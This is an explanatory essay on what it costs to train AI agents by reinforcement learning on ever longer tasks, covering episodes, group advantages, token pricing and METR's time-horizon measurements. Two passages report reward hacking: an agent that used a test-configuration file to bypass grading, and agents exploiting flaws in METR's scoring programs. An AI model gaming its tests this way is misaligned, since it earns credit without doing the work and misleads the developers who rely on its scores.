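# What it costs to train AI agents on longer and longer tasks

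## What a training episode is and what has to be paid for

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes text, a program runs any command in that text and returns the output to the model, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Much of the early work with automatic checks used mathematics problems and short programs, where an attempt is a single answer. An agent's attempt can involve a hundred or more commands and take over an hour.

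A training run includes thousands of attempts, and the developer pays for every one, whether or not it succeeds. The cost of each attempt depends on what happens during it.

### One software task, from instruction to reward

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a training run small enough to follow in detail. The three researchers work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download, on 1,700 programming tasks. A thousand of these each consist of a real code repository at a fixed version and a written request for a change.

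The attempt begins when the training system starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the repository and the software it needs, and gives the model the request. The model reasons in text and then writes a command, known as a tool call, perhaps to search the code for a function. The sandbox runs the command and adds the output, known as the tool result, to the text the model reads. The model edits a file, runs some tests of its own, reads the error message and edits again. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of building larger features in existing repositories, Kimi K2.7 Code took a median of 150 steps per task before this training and 98 after it.

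The model processes all of this text as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. The context is everything the model can use when it writes its next token: the request, its own earlier reasoning and commands, and the tool results. Mehta and colleagues allowed a context of 262,144 tokens, or nearly 200,000 words.

When the model stops, the system runs two sets of tests. The first set, which the model never sees, checks the requested behaviour. The second checks that existing behaviour still works, using the repository's own tests and, in about half the tasks, additional hidden ones. The reward is the fraction of tests in the first set that pass, or zero if any test in the second set fails. On one benchmark task with 20 written requirements, the untrained model built almost the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. Under this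 scheme it would have received 0.88, provided it broke no existing behaviour.

Scoring an attempt can require a second sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that extracts the model's changes from the working sandbox, applies them to a clean copy and runs the tests there. The team also excludes changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Over two weeks, the team's 122 training runs created about 1.2 million sandboxes for attempts and 1.9 million for grading.

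The complete sequence from instruction to reward is an episode. Much of the literature uses "rollout" or "trajectory" for the same thing.

### Groups and training steps

Whether 0.88 is a good score depends on how hard the task is, and the algorithm has no independent way of knowing. The common solution is to run the same task several times and compare the results. The number of episodes per task is the group size, which Mehta and colleagues set at eight. Each episode then receives an advantage:

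advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose that two of the eight episodes earn 1, four earn 0.5 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the best two have an advantage of +1.4, the middle four have zero, and the worst two have −1.4. The update makes the tokens of the best two more likely and those of the worst two less likely. The trainer calculates it only from tokens that the model wrote and leaves out tool results, although they take up context and processing them costs money.

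If all eight episodes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to training but still costs the full amount to run. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens to 43% of groups when each episode has a 10% chance of success, and to 66% when the chance is 5%. Partial credit of the kind Mehta and colleagues use makes some of these groups useful, because failed episodes can earn different rewards depending on how far they got.

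A training step is one update of the weights, made from a batch of finished episodes. Mehta and colleagues sampled 16 tasks at a time and ran eight episodes of each, for a batch of 128 episodes. They fed each batch to the optimizer in two halves, but for estimating costs it is simplest to count the batch as one step. Their run had 108 such steps, or roughly 13,800 episodes. *SWE-World* (2026) also uses 128 episodes per step, with 32 tasks and four episodes of each. It caps every episode at 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context and 90 minutes, partly to control cost.

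### Why the model must generate its own episodes

A developer who trains a model to imitate written demonstrations can collect them once and use them many times. Reinforcement learning allows much less reuse. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the developer generates episodes, evaluates them, updates the model, and then has to generate new episodes with the updated model.

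This is because an advantage compares things that one particular version of the model tends to do. After some updates, the model has stopped making certain mistakes and started making others, and the old episodes contain no information about the new ones. The algorithm can correct for a small gap between versions by using the ratio of each token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the episode. A ratio near one is harmless, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two versions drift apart.

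Classic versions of the method therefore assume that all the episodes in a group come from the same weights, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains, and the chips that perform the update wait while the chips that generate episodes finish. Many developers now relax this assumption. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, reports that long agent episodes left chips idle for much of the time. It uses asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the weights change and the update accepts episodes from a slightly older version of the model. This recovers idle time, but developers still have to pay for the tokens, which must come from a recent version of the model.

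Generation also uses chips less efficiently than the update does. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas the update can process a finished episode in parallel. *Libra* (2026) reports that when episodes grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, generation time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while update time rose 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527.

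Estimates of generation's share of training step time vary with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. They measured 49% themselves on a workload of fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. For agents on software tasks, *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8%, even though generation had four times as many chips as the update. Generation's share of chip-hours would therefore be higher, at about 95% if each set of chips were counted only while it was working.

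### The cost of a training step

These pieces combine into one identity:

**cost of a step = tasks per step × group size × (tokens per episode × cost per token + cost of running the environment) + cost of the weight update**

The cost of training includes every episode the developer starts, because even episodes that never contribute to the update use tokens. Mehta and colleagues discard and replace any group in which a sandbox crashed, and they exclude from the update any episode that hit a length limit.

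The developer chooses the number of *tasks per step*. Longer tasks do not change this number directly, but on a fixed budget they give the developer a reason to lower it.

*Group size* is also a choice. Longer tasks are harder, which is a reason to run more episodes per task so that at least one succeeds, but each episode also costs more, which is a reason to run fewer. Groups are not essential. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* quotes the developers of GLM-5.2, who switched to a method called PPO for long tasks. PPO uses a separately trained "critic" to estimate how good each part of an episode was. Their system summarises very long episodes partway through, which splits them into differing numbers of pieces and makes them awkward to compare within a group.

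*Tokens per episode* rises with task length, because a longer job takes more reasoning, more commands and more output to read. The figure to use is the mean, which a few very long episodes can pull well above the median. In *Libra*'s measurements, the longest tenth of episodes took over half of the generation time. The mean can also change during training. Average length on *Libra*'s agent benchmark grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code needed fewer steps after training. An estimate based on the untrained model may therefore be too high or too low.

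*Cost per token* rises within an episode as the context grows, because the model has to attend to more text for each new token and keep the stored results for that text in chip memory. Those results take up tens of gigabytes for a single long episode, according to *WAR* (2026). *Libra*'s figures are consistent with this rise, since 32 times as many tokens took 95 times as long, or about three times as long per token. Better chips, software and models lower the cost per token.

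*The cost of running the environment* grows with an episode's wall-clock time, because the sandbox stays reserved while the model is writing. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek uses the idle processors by packing up to 3,200 containers onto one machine, though the waiting sandboxes still occupy memory. Yan and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes at 1.7–4.0% of what they spent on GPUs, the chips that run and train the model. But their episodes were short, mostly with a budget of 16,384 tokens, and their GPU-hours work out to about one minute of one GPU per episode. The share could be much larger for a task whose tests run for hours or need their own GPU.

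*The weight update* takes longer as the number of tokens in the batch grows, but its time increases more slowly than generation time if *Libra*'s timings are typical. *psRL* (2026) describes an exception in some newer methods, which cut an episode into overlapping samples. Each sample repeats everything that came before it, so the trainer processes the same opening text many times. For these methods, faster generation alone does not solve the problem.

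### Three meanings of "cost per token"

One term in the identity causes more confusion than the rest, because people use "cost per token" for three different amounts of money.

The **list price** is what a customer pays. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million for input it has already processed and stored, and $50 per million for output. List prices are public and precise, so most outside estimates start from them. They can also depend on the length of the context window. In AWS's price table for the model, output costs $50 per million tokens with a window of up to 272,000 tokens and $75 per million with a longer one.

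The **developer's own computing cost** is what the chips, electricity and buildings cost per token produced. It includes chips that sit idle while the last long episode finishes, so a badly scheduled training run costs more per token than a well-scheduled one on identical hardware. Developers rarely publish this figure. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses an 85% margin in connection with Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing. This margin gives one indication of how far the computing cost is from the list price. If it applied to token sales, a dollar's worth of tokens would cost about 15 cents to produce. Companies calculate margins in several ways, so the 15 cents is an illustration rather than an estimate.

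**Forgone income** is what the developer could have earned by selling the same computing time to customers. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) equate it with the list price. At 500,000 tokens per episode, $15 per million tokens (the output price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time) and a group size of 64, it comes to $480 for one task in one training run, excluding the environment, the weight update and input tokens. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu sell training tasks and use this result to argue that laboratories should pay more for them, but the reasoning is sound when customers are queueing for capacity. It is weaker when the developer could sell the extra tokens only by cutting its price, which puts forgone income below the list price, or when the chips would otherwise stand idle overnight, which puts it close to zero.

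If computing costs a developer 15 cents for each dollar it charges, the $480 becomes $72. A team that rents chips to train an open-weight model has no sales to forgo and should use its rental bill. A large developer with more demand than its chips can serve should count the forgone income when it decides whether a training run is worthwhile, and its own computing cost when it works out how much cash the run will use. Comparisons over time should use the same definition of cost throughout, since a list price can fall because the seller accepts a thinner margin, even if a token costs just as much to produce.

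The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes a general expectation that agents' tasks, some of which would already take a person hours, will quickly grow longer. Cursor plans to adapt its training methods to match. Longer tasks mean more tokens per episode, longer-lived sandboxes and larger updates. Some factors push the cost per token up and others push it down, while cutting the number of tasks or the group size gives the model less to learn from. Whether training becomes more expensive as tasks lengthen depends on which of these terms rise and whether others can fall enough to offset them.

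## How the length of tasks that agents can do is measured

The number of tokens per episode depends on task length, so estimating training costs requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is the time a skilled person would take to do the task. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a method based on this measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to new models. The method gives each model a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

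### From human times to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead.

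The agent then attempts the same tasks six times each, within limits on tokens and time. A program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR also checks whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

**log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, the slope. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

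*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's first estimates of GPT-5's 50% horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon, 25 minutes. The first is 5.5 times the second, or about two and a half doublings, which implies a slope of 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks, 39% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

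A time horizon therefore measures difficulty in human hours, not the time the agent spends or the number of tokens it uses. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it gives no exact running times because these vary with the agent's setup and the company hosting the model. Converting human hours into tokens and dollars requires separate data on the token use and cost of attempts.

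METR also restricts what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by the same model on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. This is a problem for training with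 pass-or-fail rewards. Tasks at a model's 50% horizon have an average success rate that looks ideal for training, but on many of them every episode in a group would earn the same reward and the group would be wasted.

The time-horizon curve also combines failures that have different causes. An agent might fail half of its two-hour tasks because it runs a constant risk of making a mistake it can't recover from, or because half the tasks require something it cannot do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between such explanations, but the curve cannot.

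### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A doubling time converts into yearly growth as follows:

**growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

Seven months gives a factor of about 3.3. Later estimates are faster.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
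| March 2025, first paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 130.8 days (interval 107–161) | 7 times (5–11) |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent leading models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Both the period and the tasks changed between these figures, so they do not show a simple acceleration. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. With the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The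 doubling time over the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at 196.5 days, although that calculation uses the old estimates for the earliest models.

METR published the latest revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the doubling time of 3.6 months from a report in The Information.

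The past year is a rough test of these rates. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, a little over five hours. Growth of 3.3 times a year, which is a doubling every seven months, would have raised the longest horizon to about 18 hours by the end of 2026. Growth of 7 times would have raised it to about 37 hours, and growth of 10 times to about 53. The November update reportedly puts GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or a work week. The seven-month doubling time is clearly too slow for this period, but the result cannot show whether 7 or 10 times a year is the better estimate, particularly since the tasks changed again.

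Forecasters who knew the data well also underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, Cotra considered that much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

### Where the tasks run out

The horizons below are for a 50% chance of success. The first five come from the January 2026 release. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that affected its measurements, so its current figures may differ somewhat.

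| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
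| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | about a work week | |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite contains few tasks that the best models fail. The fit needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures, the results are compatible with a horizon of either 5 or 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

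Human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 rely on estimates. Long tasks are hard to time, since timing four experts on a 30-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work and some of them may fail. The longer tasks in the November update also have estimated times. A horizon of a work week therefore means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that somebody estimated would take a person about a work week.

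Cheating can also distort the estimate, because an agent that finds a flaw in the scoring program can earn a success without doing the work. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, both automatically and by hand, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was faulty. A missed cheat distorts the estimate most when it occurs on a long task, because there are few other long-task results to outweigh it. If two of the 14 long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved had been false successes, its success rate on long tasks would have dropped from 74% to 63%.

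Even with better data, hours may not be a sensible unit for measuring very long work. Cotra points out that a team can split most month-long software projects into parts, but cannot usefully split the debugging of one failing test. A project that takes one person a year may therefore be no harder than the hardest few weeks within it. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. Splitting matters for training costs because, whatever the horizon is, developers may not have to train on tasks that long if the work can be divided.

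### Growth rates are firmer than levels

An error that changes all the human times by the same factor affects the level of the trend but not its slope. If every human time in the suite were half its true value, correcting the error would double every model's horizon, but the ratios between models and the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this protects METR's results by rerunning METR's calculation with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because tasks that some experts fail are harder than they appear from the times of those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower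 horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives a range from about 2 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours. At the current pace of growth, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

An error that varies with task length would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Estimated times could also distort the growth rate, in either direction, if experts misjudge long tasks more than short ones.

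Nguyen and Fithian question the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. Those models are now old, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

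Their warning about longer tasks matters more for cost estimates. The relationship between human time and difficulty has been close to linear up to about 30 hours, apart from the flat stretch, but they see no reason why it must stay linear beyond that. If difficulty levels off, a small improvement in a model could add weeks to its horizon. METR's trend might still track ability well in that case. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the result was almost identical to METR's line after rescaling. But the cost of an episode depends on how much work the task involves, so cost estimates also need accurate hours.

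The estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and evaluation software. When METR reran the old tasks on new software, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, all within wide margins of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and also tests a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on the people timed and the kind of task. METR likewise expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

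### Results from work inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of a particular company's code. OpenAI has published data on tasks that its own researchers delegate to agents, and the results are considerably lower than METR's.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that should take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

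In a second report under the same title, published in November, OpenAI said that agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

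A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He compares horizons at 80% success. For models that METR has not measured, he estimates the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. This gives 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September, 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one from Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between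 June and October than the METR trend predicts.

Naam records three replies: the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data, and some delegated tasks may be impossible. The first two could account for part of the gap, because an estimate that relies on a second index includes that index's errors, and a trend set by the best model will exceed what a weaker company's models achieve. Neither fully explains a 33-fold difference when the models are the same.

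Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon, because an agent can fail only 20% of tasks at that threshold. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks cannot succeed at any length, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. To succeed at 80% overall, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length without any change in the agent's ability, but would cut the 50% horizon by only about a third. Comparisons at 80% will therefore exaggerate the gap if even a modest share of real requests is impossible.

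The two sets of human times also differ. METR times people who are new to the task, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert with the right background would need. A researcher at OpenAI who already knows the code may finish in three hours what would take a newcomer much longer. The standard of success may also differ. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests. Newsroom America reports that, on the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

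OpenAI's figures are also compatible with rapid improvement. If we assume that success in these figures falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to nearly two doublings of the horizon in about eight months, or one about every four months. That is close to METR's rate. Naam's slower figure comes from a shorter period and the more fragile 80% threshold, but a few months of data are not enough to establish which rate is right.

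METR's tasks are the better guide to the cost of training, because training also requires self-contained tasks that a program can score. A reasonable estimate would start from a horizon of about a work week (40 hours), assume that it grows by a factor of 7 to 10 each year, and allow for the starting point to be wrong by a factor of two or more. OpenAI's data suggests that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over a 40-hour job from an employee.

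## Estimating the tokens and dollars of one attempt

Estimating the cost of a horizon of 40 human hours requires converting hours into tokens and then tokens into dollars. Both conversions have large errors and depend on which tokens are counted.

### Tokens written and tokens read

An agent writes its reasoning and commands and reads the tool results. It also rereads the whole conversation before each new command, because every call to the model includes everything that came before. The number of tokens processed therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of context in each, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains. Caching stores the results of earlier processing, which makes the repeated text cheaper but does not reduce the number of tokens.

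Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, about as many steps as Kimi K2.7 Code needed per DeepSWE task after its training, and its transcript grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The average call reads about 50,000 tokens, so the model reads about 5 million in total, 50 times the length of the transcript. If the model wrote 40,000 of the 100,000 tokens and the rest were tool results, GPT-6 Astra's list prices would give roughly this bill:

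| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 40,000 | $50 | $2.00 |
| Read for the first time | 60,000 | $10 | $0.60 |
| Read again from the cache | about 5 million | $1 | about $5.00 |
| Total | | | about $7.60 |

Erdil and colleagues estimate the cost more quickly by multiplying the length of the transcript by the output price, which gives $5 here. This overprices tool results and leaves out the cost of repeated reading, but the two errors partly cancel in this example. With more calls, the estimate would fall further below the actual cost.

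Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a similar pattern in real transcripts. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from public code repositories, then examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending in detail. At every stage of the work, text reread from the cache accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars. The model spent 30% of its rounds exploring the code, 34% fixing it, and the rest setting up, testing and finishing. The cost of a round jumped when the agent brought in new text, for example by opening a file or running tests, or when it wrote a long script.

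Retries also lengthen transcripts. In the most expensive runs, agents opened and edited the same files again and again.

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context, and all their tokens count towards the episode. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured one such system on software development tasks. Input made up 53.9% of the tokens, reasoning 21.6% and other output 24.4%. Reviewing and refining the code used more tokens than writing the first version. A single agent with a long transcript reads far more than it writes, so an input-to-output ratio measured on one kind of system may be badly wrong for another.

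### Measured lengths

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average transcript on SWE-bench Verified was about 20,000 tokens long. In their experience, the tasks that leading laboratories used for training already averaged about 100,000. They also cited Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. They extended that trend by one year to get their figure of 500,000 tokens per episode.

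The published training runs of 2026 do not confirm the extrapolation. Mehta and colleagues' run and *SWE-World* both had context limits well below 500,000 tokens, so a transcript of that length would fit only if the agent summarised it partway through. The leading laboratories may well train on longer episodes, but they rarely publish the lengths.

Evaluators set much larger allowances. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task in April 2025, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) collected typical budgets for several benchmarks and then tested models with larger ones. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.

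| Date | Setting | Tokens | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | about 20,000 | average transcript |
| August 2025 | training tasks at leading laboratories | about 100,000 | average transcript |
| April 2025 | METR's tests of o3 | about 16 million | allowance per task |
| 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, typical budgets | 473,000 to 16 million | limit on tokens read and written |
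| 2026 | TerminalBench, typical budgets | 932,000 to 7.3 million | limit on tokens read and written |
| 2026 | AI Security Institute, seven benchmarks | 5 million to 100 million | limit on tokens read and written |

The figures in this table rise from 20,000 to 100 million mostly because they count different things. The upper budget for SWE-Bench Pro works out to 64,000 tokens per turn over 250 turns, and most of those must be text that the model had already read. On SWE-bench Verified, Erdil and colleagues counted 20,000 tokens per transcript, while Bai and colleagues counted every token processed and found a difference of about 7 million between the tasks that used the most and the fewest. Multiplying a total of this kind by the output price will give a cost many times too high.

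A limit is also a poor estimate of how much agents use. METR told the philosopher Toby Ord that it runs each model until performance stops improving and doesn't worry about going well past that point.

Token use varies between models and between runs of the same model. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When one model attempted one task four times, the largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Bai and colleagues asked the agents to predict their own token use before starting, but the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated. A developer therefore needs to run a pilot on a sample of the real tasks, repeat each task several times, and separately count the tokens written, read for the first time and read from the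 cache.

### The length exponent

A pilot covers only tasks that exist now. To estimate the cost of longer ones, a developer needs a rule for how tokens grow with task length:

**tokens per episode = constant × (human time)^a**

The number *a* is the length exponent. If it is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long uses twice as many tokens. If it is 0.7, doubling the human time raises token use by 62%, and if it is 1.5, by 183%. Two measurements at different lengths are enough to calculate it:

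**a = log(ratio of tokens) ÷ log(ratio of human times)**

No published dataset gives both token counts and task lengths for long training tasks, so the estimates below combine separate growth rates for the two. For tokens, three rows use the fivefold yearly growth in transcripts. For task length, two rows use METR's trends and one uses a figure from Kwa, a main author of METR's first paper, who said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after its publication, or about elevenfold a year.

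The last row uses long-run figures from Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He estimates that tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, while task length grew from a few seconds to a few hours. The table uses three seconds and two hours for these lengths.

| Growth in tokens | Growth in task length | Length exponent |
|---|---|---|
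| 5 times a year | 11 times a year (Kwa, 2025) | 0.67 |
| 5 times a year | 7 times a year (METR, since 2023) | 0.83 |
| 5 times a year | 3.3 times a year (METR, first paper) | 1.35 |
| 100,000 times in seven years | 2,400 times | 1.5 |

These estimates are weak because the transcripts and the horizons come from different tasks, and nobody has shown that laboratories lengthened their training tasks at the same rate as METR's horizon. The horizons could also be off by about a factor of two either way, according to Kwa. If the errors at the start and end of the nine months ran in opposite directions, a sixfold rise could be as small as 1.5-fold or as large as 24-fold.

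The models changed too. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve tasks within their reach. These efficiency gains hide some of the growth that comes from longer tasks, so the exponent for a single fixed model would be higher than these trends imply. The long-run estimate overstates the exponent, because it includes the one-off change from models that answered immediately to models that reason at length and use tools.

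Human time is also a poor predictor of how many tokens an individual task will use. In Bai and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between experts' time estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11% of tasks rated over an hour used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes. These errors partly cancel in a large batch, so a developer can still budget with the exponent if it is right on average.

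Estimates for long tasks are uncertain because they depend heavily on the exponent. On tasks that take people one to two hours, a successful GPT-5 attempt in METR's data cost a median of $1.29, or about 230,000 tokens at the average of GPT-5's input and output prices. Scaling up from there at the same price per token, an attempt at a 40-hour task would use about 2 million tokens ($12) with an exponent of 0.67, 6 million ($34) with an exponent of 1, and 32 million ($178) with an exponent of 1.5. The transcript-based exponents could also be too low, because the total number of tokens read can grow faster than the transcript.

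### Ord's case that longer tasks cost more per hour

Data on dollar costs avoids some of these problems. Ord asks how the "hourly" cost of agents is changing, which he defines as the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a human would take, so the hourly cost can be compared directly with a wage. A task ten times as long costs ten times as much if the hourly cost stays constant, and more than that if the hourly cost rises with task length.

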